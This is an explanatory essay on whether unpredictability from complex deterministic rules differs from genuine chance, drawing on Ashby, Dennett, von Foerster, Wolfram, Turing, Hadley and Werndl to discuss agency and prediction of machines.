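# Too Complex to Predict or Truly Indeterministic: Whether the Difference Matters for Agency and for Controlling Robots

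## What is a transition function, and how can a system fail to have one?

A transition function is a rule that assigns exactly one next state to each combination of a system's current state and input. An observer who knows this function, the current state and the future inputs can predict what the system will do, given enough computing power. Observers often cannot make this prediction. The function may exist but be hidden from them or take too long to compute, or it may not exist because the current state and input do not determine the next state. Philosophers of mind ask whether this difference matters when people describe a system as an agent, meaning something that acts towards goals. Engineers face a version of the same question when they have to control robots that behave unexpectedly.

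Two boxes each have a lamp on the lid that is either on or off in any given second. In the first box, a long program turns one large number into another every second, and the lamp lights when a chosen binary digit of the result is 1. In the second, a Geiger tube counts decays from a radioactive source, and the lamp lights when the count for that second is odd. Devices like the second box exist. In *Randomness from Radiation*, Zafar, Kamran and colleagues (2024) generated random numbers from the counts that a Geiger-Müller tube recorded near cobalt-60 and strontium-90. *A Comprehensive Review of Quantum Random Number Generators* (2022) describes a similar method that writes the count for a fixed interval in binary and keeps the last digit, so a count of 2 (10 in binary) yields 0.

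Someone who sees only the lamps flickering on the lids can't predict either one. The builder of the first box could list tomorrow's flashes in advance, but the builder of the second could not, on the usual reading of quantum physics. Does that difference make one box a better candidate for agency than the other, or harder to control?

### States, inputs and rules

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) defines a state as any well-defined condition of a system that an observer could recognise if it recurred. His first example of a machine is an iron frame that holds heavy beads on springs. The beads follow the same path whenever they are released from the same position. A transition function *f* takes a state *s* and an input *x* and returns a single next state, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *x*). Ashby called such a rule single-valued. Two states can lead to the same next state, as when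 B and C both lead to A, but the rule is not single-valued if one state has two possible next states, as when A leads to "B or D".

A transition function records which state follows which and leaves out the causes. Ashby's example was a clock. The list of things that drive the hands (the mainspring, the oil on the pivots, the forces between atoms of iron) has no definite end, yet the rule for the hands is just *n*′ = *n* + *k*. So denying that a system has a transition function is a claim about how its states follow one another, and not knowing the mechanism is not enough to support that claim.

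A stochastic rule is weaker because it gives only a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *x*) for every possible next state, given the current state and input, with at least one of these probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. In Ashby's example, the starting state is the number 4, and a coin toss at each step adds 1 for heads and nothing for tails. The tosses T T H H H T H T T H produce the series 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9. Other tosses produce other series, so the rule and the starting state fix only a set of possible histories.

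A probabilistic rule can be arbitrarily close to a transition function, which is the extreme case in which every probability is 0 or 1. In a three-state system of Ashby's, A goes to B, B goes to A and C stays where it is, each with probability 0.9. The rest of the time, a different transition occurs. Raising each 0.9 to 1 would give the system an ordinary transition function.

The full state of a system is everything about it that affects its future, whether or not anyone can see it. The visible state is the part that a given observer can see. A system is deterministic if its full state at one time fixes its full state at every later time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* states determinism as a thesis about the whole world, since something can always arrive from outside any smaller region. For example, light from Sirius may reach a stargazer tonight and keep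 her outdoors, though nothing in the solar system a month ago settled that it would come. For a single machine, the input *x* must include whatever arrives from outside, and the machine is deterministic if its full state and its inputs together fix what follows.

### Three meanings of "there is no transition function"

Someone who says a system has no transition function may mean one of three things. The visible state may not determine what happens next, even though the full state does. The full state may not determine it either, but a stochastic rule may still give the probability of each outcome. Or the outcomes may not even have stable probabilities.

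A transition function can disappear when part of a system is hidden. For example, suppose a hidden counter repeatedly cycles through 0, 1 and 2, moving one step a second, and lights a lamp only at 0.

| Counter now | Lamp now | Counter next | Lamp next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | 1 | off |
| 1 | off | 2 | off |
| 2 | off | 0 | on |

An observer who sees the counter has a transition function: *f*(0) = 1, *f*(1) = 2, *f*(2) = 0. An observer who sees only the lamp finds that "on" always leads to "off", but "off" leads sometimes to "off" and sometimes to "on", so no function on {on, off} fits the record. Let *h*(*s*) be what the observer sees when the system is in state *s*. A function on the visible states exists only if any two full states with the same *h* also have the same *h* one step later. Counter positions 1 and 2 fail this condition because both look like "off", but position 1 is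 followed by "off" and position 2 by "on".

Frequencies would also mislead this observer. Over a long run, "off" leads to "on" exactly half the time, so the observer could write a stochastic rule that gives this change a probability of 1/2, and further observations would confirm that figure. But the rule would be wrong, because it permits dark spells of one second or five, while the real ones always last two.

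The observer can still predict the lamp's next reading from the last two, because on-off leads to off, off-off to on, and off-on to off. Ashby stated the general rule that an observer who sees only part of a determinate system may be able to restore predictability by taking its history into account. In his example, two observers study the same box. The first sees a component Z and reports that a certain behaviour appears whenever Z is at *y* and the input is α. The second cannot see Z, but notices that the behaviour appears whenever the input is α and was µ one step before. The first can insist that the box has no memory, and the second that it must have one. Ashby declined to take sides because they are describing different systems, one that includes Z and one that doesn't.

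Past readings help an observer predict the system only if the hidden part has affected them, and the observer may need a great many. If the counter ran through a million positions instead of three, the observer might need the last 999,999 readings to predict the next flash. The box with the long program is also a case of hidden state, since it has a transition function but its lid does not show the state the function acts on.

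Radioactive decay is the standard candidate for a system that has only a stochastic rule. The probability that an atom decays between times *t* and *t* + d*t* is λe^(−λ*t*) d*t*, where λ is a constant of the material, so the chance that it survives beyond *t* is e^(−λ*t*). If it has already survived for a time *a*, its chance of lasting a further *t* is e^(−λ(*a*+*t*)) divided by e^(−λ*a*), which is e^(−λ*t*), the same as for a new atom. *Generation of 1 Gb full entropy random numbers with the enhanced-NRBG method* (2021) applies the same law to the pulses from a large, long-lived sample. The wait for the next pulse does not depend on earlier waits, and the number of pulses in a fixed time follows a Poisson distribution. The trick that worked on the counter therefore fails, because a longer record only improves the estimate of the average rate.

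It is still a rule the builder can calculate with. If the average count per second is *m*, the chance of an even count, which leaves the lamp dark, is (1 + e^(−2*m*))/2. At *m* = 3, that is about 0.501. Moving the source away until *m* is 0.5 raises the chance to about 0.68. Zafar and colleagues examined the effect of distance from the source, along with the effects of recording time and the choice of source.

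It is less certain than textbooks suggest that radioactive decay lacks a transition function on the full state. According to the usual account, the fullest possible description of a radium atom does not determine when it will decay. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that quantum mechanics also has deterministic versions. In many-worlds interpretations, the basic equation applies without interruption and gives a complete description. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, particles have definite positions at all times and a further equation guides them. Given a suitable spread of starting positions, the theory's predictions match those of standard non-relativistic quantum mechanics. If Bohm was right, the Geiger box is a hidden-counter box whose counter nobody can read. However, the philosopher David Wallace has argued that Bohm's theory does not yet offer an alternative to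 the quantum field theories of modern particle physics.

The remaining possibility is that no stable probability exists. Ashby proposed a practical test in which an observer records how often an event occurs until the frequency settles, starts afresh, and compares the estimates. If several estimates of the frequency of rain at Manchester disagree badly, rain there has no constant probability. Such a failure proves little when the state includes only what is visible. For example, records that mix summer and winter may disagree until the observer adds the season to the state.

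The clearest examples of systems whose full state does not determine their later states come from idealised physics. Three identical point particles that collide at the same instant, from directions 120 degrees apart, can rebound in many ways that conserve momentum, and Newtonian particle mechanics does not determine which one occurs. John Norton's dome (2003) is a frictionless surface with a ball at rest on its top. Norton argued that Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there forever, or to start sliding at any moment and in any direction. The laws assign no probabilities to these outcomes. Other philosophers, including David Malament, have questioned whether the dome is a proper Newtonian system.

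Which events lack a probability also depends on what a probability is. Ashby treated probabilities as frequencies and told his readers not to ask for the probability of life on Mars. On that strict view, any event that never recurs lacks a probability, so the category includes much more than domes and colliding points.

### Determinism and predictability

Determinism is a claim about a system, while predictability is a particular observer's ability to say in advance what the system will do, given their data and computing power. Pierre-Simon Laplace blurred the two in 1820, when he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and was therefore uncertain of nothing. Karl Popper later defined determinism in terms of predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counters that, for finite agents inside the world, the two are "simply not logically connected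 at all".

The counter and lamp show that a system can be deterministic without being predictable to every observer. One observer can predict the box from what she sees at a glance and the other cannot, but the box is deterministic throughout, and nothing in it changes when the second observer lifts the lid. A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. If radioactive decay is a matter of chance, no fact determines which of a million atoms will decay within one half-life, yet about 500,000 of them will, give or take about 500.

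Ashby gave a more everyday example, an insect that moves between the bank of a pool, the water and the undersides of pebbles. From the bank it goes to the water three times in four and otherwise stays. From the water it goes to the bank three times in four and otherwise under a pebble. From under a pebble it goes to the bank one time in eight. A single insect has only a stochastic rule, not a transition function. A very large crowd of them very nearly has a transition function, because the number on the bank at the next step is close to a quarter of those now on the bank, plus three quarters of those in the water, plus an eighth of those under pebbles.

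### Three ways to predict a machine

A system has agency when it acts towards goals. Philosophers disagree about whether agency is a fact about the system or holds only relative to an observer, and formal definitions differ on this too. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question through prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies, or stances, that a person can take to predict a thing's behaviour.

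In the physical stance, she works from the thing's material make-up and the laws of nature. A strip of two metals in a thermostat bends as the room cools, and at a certain temperature it closes a contact. In principle the same method covers a chess computer. One could trace the electrical effects of a typed move through the circuits to the printed reply, though Dennett thought the labour pointless. He added that quantum indeterminacies would cancel out in a digital machine unless someone had built in a radium "randomizer" or something similar. The physical stance is useful when things break, because it alone can predict a malfunction.

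Someone taking the design stance predicts what a system will do by assuming that each part does its job, whatever it is made of. Anyone who sees a thermostat set to 20 degrees can predict that the heating will come on below 20, without knowing whether the thermostat uses a metal strip or a chip. To predict a chess computer's moves this way, one follows its program step by step. In Dennett's judgement, the best chess programs were already too complex by 1971 for even their own designers to do this.

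The intentional stance does not use the program either. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Against a chess computer, this means looking for the best move. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, noted that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering, so the method narrows the options even when it cannot identify a single move. It fails where the program has a weakness that a rational player would not have. The thermostat is the limiting case. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, in presenting Dennett's view, explains that the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived a temperature below 65 degrees and wanted 65. But an engineer who understands the device gains nothing from this kind of explanation.

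People sometimes attribute beliefs and wants to a system even when its physics is well understood. Beim Graben (2018) describes an example in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed snake-like chains that swam about, picked up stray spheres and grew faster as they did so. The physics of these swimmers is well understood, but a journalist who watched them still wrote that they act hungry.

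Dennett held that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it works for a given system is an objective fact. He had also written, in the 1971 paper, that a chess player who treats the computer as an opponent with beliefs and goals can disregard what it is made of, where it came from, whether it is conscious, and whether its operations are determinate.

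## In what ways can a rule exist and still be beyond an observer?

An observer can know that a system follows a fixed rule and still fail to predict its behavior. She may not know the starting state precisely enough, or she may not know which rule the system follows. Even if she knows both, she may be unable to work out the outcome before it happens, or she may have no method that is certain to give an answer at all. Announcing a forecast can also change the outcome. Solving one of these problems usually doesn't solve the others, although people describe them all as "too complicated to compute".

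### Small errors that grow

The doubling map takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part (*x*′ = 2*x* mod 1). So 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Anyone can apply the rule, but each step doubles any error in *x*. If an observer measures the starting number to within one millionth, her forecast may be off by two millionths after one step and four millionths after two. After 20 steps the possible error has grown by a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576, and covers the whole range from 0 to 1. To forecast ten steps further, she must start with an error 1,024 times smaller.

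In many systems, a small initial error δ₀ grows to about δ₀e^(λ*t*) after a time *t*. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which neighbouring starting points separate. If the observer can tolerate an error of Δ, her forecasts are good up to a horizon of

*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

For the doubling map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.693 per step. With δ₀ at one millionth and Δ at 1, the horizon is 13.8/0.693, or about 20 steps. The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so each thousandfold improvement adds about ten steps.

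In binary, doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and the map then discards the digit that crosses the point. A lamp that lights whenever *x* is at least 1/2 therefore shows the digits of the starting number one by one. After 20 readings, the observer knows the first 20 digits, but she knows nothing about the next one unless the digits follow a pattern.

In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, the physicist Cristopher Moore (1990) called systems such as the horseshoe map chaotic but not complex. This map stretches and folds a region of the plane, and physicists find it in the motion of damped pendulums and of particle beams in accelerators. A forecast *t* steps ahead needs roughly *t* digits of the starting state, but the observer only has to look up the right digit.

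An observer who knows the starting number exactly doesn't face this obstacle. The doubling map takes 1/7 to 2/7, then to 4/7 and back to 1/7, so a million steps after starting at 1/7 it will be at 2/7. But nobody can measure a physical quantity exactly, and better instruments only let an observer predict somewhat further ahead. Averages are easier to predict, since for almost every starting number the lamp is on half the time. Sensitivity can also be useful, because a small nudge is enough to steer the system.

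### Too many candidate rules

An observer of the doubling map at least knows the rule, whereas an observer of a closed box has to infer its rule from its inputs and outputs. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster (2003), in *How Recursive is Communication?*, divided such boxes into trivial and non-trivial machines.

A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. Von Foerster's example turns A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A. With four letters, there are 24 possible machines if each input has a different output, and 4^4 = 256 if inputs may share an output. Four trials, one for each letter, are enough to identify the machine.

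A non-trivial machine also has an inner state that changes as it operates, so A may produce B now and D a moment later. Von Foerster counted *n*^(*nz*) possible machines with *n* symbols and *z* inner states. Four symbols and 24 inner states give 4^96, or about 6.3 × 10^57. An observer who had tested one candidate every microsecond since the beginning of the universe would have tested only a tiny fraction of them. With 256 inner states, the count is 2^2048, a number of more than 600 digits. These figures are too low because they count only the ways to assign outputs, not the rules by which one inner state leads to the next.

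Ashby built a box with four inputs, four outputs and four inner states, and asked graduate students to work out its rule overnight. They were still filling in tables at six in the morning. According to von Foerster, Ashby then told them there were 10^126 possibilities. That figure looks too high for the box as described. There are 16 combinations of input and state, each with 16 possible pairs of output and next state, so there are 16^16, or about 2 × 10^19, possible rules. Checking one per microsecond would still take more than half a million years.

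A trivial machine with a thousand symbols has 10^3000 possible rules, but a thousand trials are enough to identify the right one, because each trial rules out nearly all the remaining candidates. The main difficulty is hidden state. Each test changes the machine's state, and the observer may be unable to restore the old one and try another input. Some states may also be very hard to reach. For example, until someone enters the right code, a lock that opens for a single ten-digit code looks exactly like a lock that never opens.

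With enough data, an algorithm can still find the rule. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) presents an algorithm for Moore machines, which have finitely many states and outputs that depend only on the current state. (They are named after Edward Moore, not Cristopher Moore.) Given enough examples, the algorithm finds a machine equivalent to the one that produced them. However, an observer who doesn't know how many states the machine has can't tell when she has enough examples, because any finite record also fits another machine that will later behave differently.

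The observer can get round this obstacle by opening the box. A reset button or a reliable upper limit on the number of states would also help. Fischer (2014) argued that the Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, has the same structure as von Foerster's non-trivial machine. Its rotors turn as the operator types, so pressing the same key twice usually lights two different letters. Someone who knows the wiring and the day's settings can work out every letter in advance. Fischer denied that this kind of unpredictability explains human spontaneity.

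### No shortcut

An observer who knows both the rule and the exact starting state may still need a great deal of computation to predict what follows. Stephen Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, pointed out that she can always calculate a physical system's behaviour by simulating each step. For some systems there is a shortcut. For example, to find where the doubling map takes 1/7 after a million steps, she needs only the remainder of 2^1,000,000 on division by 7, which takes about 20 squarings. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no such shortcut exists, so that predicting it takes about as much computation as the system itself performs.

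Wolfram's best-known candidate is Rule 30, which acts on an endless row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour holds a 1, the cell's new value is the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value. Otherwise, the cell copies its left-hand neighbour. When the row starts with a single 1, the centre cell runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues with no visible pattern. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for determining whether this sequence ever becomes periodic, whether 0 and 1 are equally common in the long run, and whether computing the *n*th value takes an effort at least proportional to *n*. (Plain simulation takes on the order of *n*² cell updates.) *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that the sequence does not become periodic in its first billion steps, but this does not rule out its becoming periodic later.

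As of September 2026 all three questions were open, and the proved results are much narrower:

- Erica Jen showed that a finite starting pattern can produce at most one column that ever becomes periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) adds that no finite pattern can keep a column constant for ever. Under the simpler Rule 90, by contrast, two 1s placed either side of the centre keep it at 0 for good.
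- *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) contains a proof that if fair coin tosses fill the starting row, the centre cell is 1 with probability exactly 1/2 at every later step. This does not cover the row with a single 1, where nothing is random.
- A finite automaton that read the binary digits of *n* and returned the *n*th value would be a dramatic shortcut, since a million has only 20 binary digits. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) establishes that any such automaton, if it reads the last digit first, needs at least 8,191 states. That excludes small automata of this type and leaves every other kind of shortcut open.

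Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible, but there is a proof that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a forecaster could take any program and find its output after *t* steps in far fewer than *t* steps. Someone could then write a program that runs the forecaster on the program's own code, outputs the opposite of the forecast, and still finishes within *t* steps, so the forecast would be wrong. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a precise version of this, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965.

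Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence goes much further, holding that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as those of any computer. This would make irreducibility common in nature. The principle is a conjecture, and the evidence for it consists of very simple systems that turn out to be universal, meaning that they can run any program. Stephen Wolfram, LLC's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* records one example, a machine with two states and three symbols that Alex Smith proved universal. Universality shows that a system can carry out hard computations from suitable starting states, but not that it does so from the starting state an observer cares about.

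An observer can predict an irreducible system by simulating it on a faster computer. If her machine runs the same rule a thousand times as fast as the system, she can compute the next day's behaviour in under two minutes. The builder of the box with the long program could list its flashes in this way. Predicting in less detail may also help. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found in 2004 that some automata with no apparent shortcut become predictable when the observer groups cells into blocks and follows only the blocks.

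### No general method

Faster computing doesn't help answer some questions about the long run. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a head that moves along an unlimited tape. At each step, a finite table determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. Some states stop the machine. The halting problem is to determine whether a given machine, started on a given tape, will ever reach one of these states.

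In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, continues for ever if H outputs "it halts", and stops if H outputs "it never halts". H would be wrong about D whichever result it gave.

Each step is still easy to compute, because it only requires looking up one line of the table. An observer can also find out whether the machine stops within a million steps by running it for that long. Finding out whether it ever stops is harder. If it does stop, she will eventually see it, but as long as it keeps running, she can't rule out that it will stop later.

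Undecidability means that no single method works for all machines, as Turing proved, but the question can still be answered for particular machines. Moore's example was a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and halts only if it finds one. Nobody knew in 1990 whether it would halt, but Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, published in 1995, shows that it won't.

Many other questions have the same status. *More Really is Different* (2008) cites Rice's theorem, under which every non-trivial question about how a program's outputs depend on its inputs is undecidable. Similar problems arise in arithmetic. One rule halves a whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating the rule from 7 gives a sequence that climbs to 52 and reaches 1 after 16 steps. *Undecidable problems* (2012) notes that mathematicians have proved that a generalised version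 of the question of whether such sequences always reach 1 is undecidable.

Moore showed that predicting the motion of a single particle can amount to solving the halting problem. He began with a rule he called a generalized shift, which acts on an endless string of 0s and 1s with a marker at one point. The rule replaces a few digits around the marker according to a table, then shifts the whole string one place left or right. In one of his examples, the string is …0001.1000…, and the digits around the marker are 1.10. The rule replaces them with 0.11 and shifts the string left, which restores the original string, so this string never changes.

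Moore turned any Turing machine into a generalized shift by writing the machine's internal state onto its tape. He then read the digits on either side of the marker as the two coordinates of a point, and described a finite number of curved mirrors that would bounce a particle back through a plane so that each crossing applied the shift's rule once. Halting corresponds to the particle crossing the plane inside a certain region. No algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever cross there, even when the starting point is an exactly known fraction.

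Undecidability has little to do with sensitivity to initial conditions. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) quotes the contrast between a chaotic system, which "exponentially amplifies ignorance of its initial condition", and an undecidable one, which cannot be predicted even by an observer who knows its initial condition exactly. In Moore's example, nearby starting points separate more slowly than they do under the doubling map. Their distance grows roughly as 2 to the power √*t*, so an error of a millionth would take something like 400 steps to fill the range instead of 20. Undecidability and sensitivity can still occur together. In *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, Delvenne, Kürka and Blondel proved that a universal system in their sense must be sensitive at one or more points, and they constructed one that is also chaotic.

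No real machine is strictly undecidable in this way, because the proofs need an unlimited tape or infinitely precise coordinates. A deterministic device with *k* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^*k* states, so it must stop or start repeating itself within that many steps, and an observer could settle every question about its future by running it that long. This is impractical for large *k*, since 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, the observer can add a deadline. The question "Will it enter the region within an hour?" is decidable if the observer can compute each step and knows how many steps the hour contains. These limits matter for theories that make undecidability a requirement for agency.

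### Forecasts that change the outcome

The last obstacle remains even for an observer who has the rule, the exact state and unlimited computing power. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red and a green light. It takes as input a prediction of which light it will flash next, then flashes the other one. Philosophers call this a counterpredictive device. Its transition function has only two lines, *f*(green) = red and *f*(red) = green, and the box would be easy to build, but nobody who has to enter their prediction into it can predict correctly.

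Suppose a predictor prints *P*, which is 0 or 1, and a device then performs an action *A*, also 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds if *P* = *A*, but the device sees *P* and is built so that *A* = not-*P*. Success would therefore require *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. Michael Scriven introduced this puzzle in 1965 and took it to reveal an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, replied that the argument does not require the device to be human and involves nothing undetermined.

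This is consistent with determinism because the laws and the starting state still fix both *P* and *A*. If the predictor is built to print 0 whenever it finds no consistent answer, it will print 0 and the device will perform 1. An onlooker who doesn't reveal a prediction to the device can foresee this. The predictor may even compute that the device will perform 1, but printing 1 would make the device perform 0. In Rummens and Cuypers's terms, the universe allows external prediction, by someone outside it, but not always embedded prediction, by a part of it. The onlooker's prediction can match *A* because it is a third quantity, separate from *P*, whereas the embedded predictor's prediction is *P* itself, which the laws ensure will differ from *A*.

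Scriven had concluded that the available information must imply either a false prediction or none. Rummens and Cuypers traced this mistake to confusing what the information logically implies with what a physical predictor can print. The information implies that *A* will be 1, but printing that conclusion is a further event with its own effects. Calculating faster doesn't help as long as the predictor must commit to a prediction at a fixed time that leaves the device long enough to react.

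Even if everything follows from the past, Ismael argues, determinism does not guarantee that anyone inside the world can predict perfectly and so avoid this trap. Something the observer has not recorded can always arrive and interfere, as with the light from Sirius. Relativity makes this unavoidable, because light from some of the places that could affect a later event has not yet reached her. This explains why nobody inside the world could foresee everything, but the red and green box does not depend on missing information. It would defeat its predictor even on a sealed tabletop where she knew every relevant fact.

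In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson questions what determinism means without predictability. He imagines someone who holds that all events are predetermined by "God's Encyclopedia", which only God can read. This view is compatible with any events, so it is empty unless it also includes something such as simplicity, locality or actual predictability. An appeal to an observer outside the universe is open to this objection. But the counterpredictive device has a simple, local rule that anyone can test by feeding it predictions, so calling it deterministic is not empty.

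Philosophers still disagree about what the puzzle shows. Takacs traces it to Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that physical and logical obstacles prevent a system from predicting itself, and that classical mechanics is therefore indeterminate in a way that resembles quantum mechanics. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) rejects the claim that the paradox makes a deterministic universe fundamentally unpredictable. Kurt Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible but that "no mischievous person will learn it", according to notes quoted in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*. The device suggests the weaker conclusion that a mischievous person could learn the theory and still act against any forecast that someone showed them in time.

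The simplest remedy is to keep the forecast secret. If an observer learns that a colleague will tell the box "green" and writes "red" in a sealed envelope, she will be right. Often secrecy isn't necessary. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of Jupiter, because astronomers' calculations disturb its orbit too little to matter. Public forecasts about people are harder to get right. Ismael notes, for example, that published election forecasts affect who turns out to vote.

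Even then, a public forecast can sometimes be correct. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that this is possible for elections if voters react smoothly to the published figure. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote with no forecast, and loses one point for every five points that the forecast gives her. A forecast of 60 would be wrong, because she would lose 12 points and get 48, but a forecast of 50 would be correct, because she would lose 10. This can't work for the box with two lights, because there is no value between its two outcomes.

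## Can any observation tell a complicated rule from real chance?

An observer usually can't tell from watching a machine whether it follows a fixed rule or draws on chance. Turing (1950) made this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* about digital computers with a random element, which might have an instruction to throw a die, or do something equivalent electronically, and store the result. He wrote that a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π can behave in much the same way. Some people said that a computer with a random element had free will, though Turing preferred not to use that phrase.

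Suppose a toy car turns left when the next digit of π is even and right when it is odd. The digits 3141592653 send it right, right, left, right, right, right, left, left, right, right. The turns look haphazard, but an observer who thinks of π can check the idea against the next hundred. If they all match, luck is a poor explanation, because a car that tossed coins would match about once in 10^30 attempts. Observation can therefore expose a rule if the observer thinks of the right one, but it can't show in the same way that there is no rule, because she may not have tried the right one yet.

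### What a record of decisions can show

The physicist Mark Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, argues for the stronger claim that no conceivable test could distinguish the decisions of an indeterministic agent from those of a complicated automaton. His example is a fairground figure that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. A lever inside a box determines which it does. In one version, a cog flips the lever every time, so the figure drinks on alternate turns. Adding a second cog that flips the lever every seventh time makes the pattern hard to spot, and a box with ten cogs could have ten billion internal states.

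Hadley then adds several kinds of randomness. The maker could encode a table of random numbers in a wheel as present and missing teeth. A clock could count nanoseconds and set the lever according to whether the count is odd or even when the coin drops. A quantum measurement could give a 50:50 result. According to Hadley, an observer who can't see inside the box has no practical way to tell these versions apart. Someone could even record the quantum device's output and cut it into the wheel.

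Any list of *n* yes-or-no decisions could have come from a wheel with *n* positions or from *n* tosses of a fair coin, which produce any particular list with probability 2^(−*n*). So no finite record strictly excludes either source.

Hadley adds the condition that the mechanism must be complex compared with the number of decisions. A wheel with 1,000 positions starts repeating itself at the 1,001st decision, and an observer who records 10,000 decisions will notice. If she knows that a machine has only 20 bits of memory and no outside input, a few million decisions without a repeating cycle would show that it has no transition function. If the machine had much more memory, she could never wait long enough to see whether it repeats.

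She might learn more by copying the machine. Hadley notes that replicas of a deterministic automaton would all make the same decision if someone set them up identically and inserted the coins at the same nanosecond. Replicas that each contained a Geiger tube would soon disagree. But disagreement is evidence of chance only if the replicas started out the same, and in a chaotic mechanism a difference too small to measure would be enough to make them disagree.

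He challenges believers in indeterministic free will to say how they would test a visitor for it when the visitor steps out of a rocket in a spacesuit. Asking the visitor wouldn't help, since a programmer can easily make a robot answer "yes".

### Deterministic systems that match coin tosses

Hadley's wheel matches a chance process because someone has cut the results into it. The philosopher Charlotte Werndl proved in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2009) that many deterministic systems, including some that physicists use as models, can match a chance process without a stored list of results.

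In her definition, a deterministic system consists of a set of possible states, a transition function *T* that can be run backwards, and a probability for each region of states. An observation function Φ assigns a reading to every state. In her main results, Φ has only finitely many possible readings, as any real instrument does. For example, a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree from 0 to 100 has 1,001 readings, each covering a range of temperatures. A stochastic process is observationally equivalent to the system under Φ if it has the same possible readings and gives every sequence of readings the same probability as the system does.

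The doubling map's lamp shows the binary digits of the starting number *x* one by one. If someone picks *x* uniformly between 0 and 1, the lamp goes on, off, on exactly when *x* begins 0.101 in binary, and so lies between 5/8 and 6/8. That interval has length 1/8, which is also the probability that a fair coin lands heads, tails, heads. Every sequence of *n* readings likewise corresponds to an interval of length 2^(−*n*), the probability of any given sequence of *n* tosses. The lamp's readings therefore have exactly the same statistics as a fair coin's tosses, and no statistical test on them can tell the two apart.

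Werndl uses a version called the baker's system, which keeps the digits that the doubling map discards. Its state is a point (*x*, *y*) in a square with sides of length 1. If *x* is below 1/2, the next state is (2*x*, *y*/2), and otherwise it is (2*x* − 1, (*y* + 1)/2). So *x* follows the doubling map, and each digit it loses becomes the first digit of *y*. The rule also describes a particle that bounces off several mirrors and keeps returning to the same square. An observer who notes only whether it hits the left or right half of the square gets a sequence like a series of coin tosses. From *x* = 0.824, for example, she records right, right, left, right, left, left.

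All the chance in this example comes from the choice of starting point. If every run started at *x* = 1/7, the readings would repeat left, left, right forever. The rule matches a coin when the starting points are spread uniformly.

Werndl's general theorem covers systems in which *T* leaves the probability of every region unchanged and no region with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 ever returns exactly to itself, ignoring differences of probability zero. For any choice of finitely many readings, at least two of which have positive probability, some reading leaves the next one uncertain. A finer instrument changes the stochastic process but never removes the uncertainty. The counter that cycles through 0, 1 and 2 does not meet the second condition, because position 0 has probability 1/3 and returns to itself after three steps.

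The theorem applies to the baker's system and to two hard balls bouncing in a box. Mathematicians conjecture that it applies to any number of balls in a box, but this is very hard to prove. Many other Newtonian systems have separate stable and unstable regions, so the theorem can at best apply within one region.

The theorem also concerns only what an observer can predict from her present reading. It covers, for example, a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step, although this system isn't chaotic. An observer who sees only which half of the circle the point is in can't always predict the next reading from the current one, but she can work out the point's position more and more closely as her record grows. Werndl (2011), in *On the observational equivalence of continuous-time deterministic and indeterministic descriptions*, notes that for a class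 called Kolmogorov systems, however, even an infinite record of past readings would not make the next one certain.

Conversely, for every stochastic process, there is a deterministic system that produces the same observations with the same probabilities. For a series of coin tosses, each state of the system is a complete list of past and future results, with a marker at the present toss. The rule moves the marker one place along at each step, and the observer sees only the result at the marker. Each state has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic, and the lists have the same probabilities as the coin's sequences of results.

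Werndl calls this construction a cheat because its states already contain the future. She compares it to arguing that Fred died later because he was fatally wounded at noon. It is unknown whether every stochastic process has a deterministic equivalent that avoids the cheat, but the baker's system is one for coin tosses.

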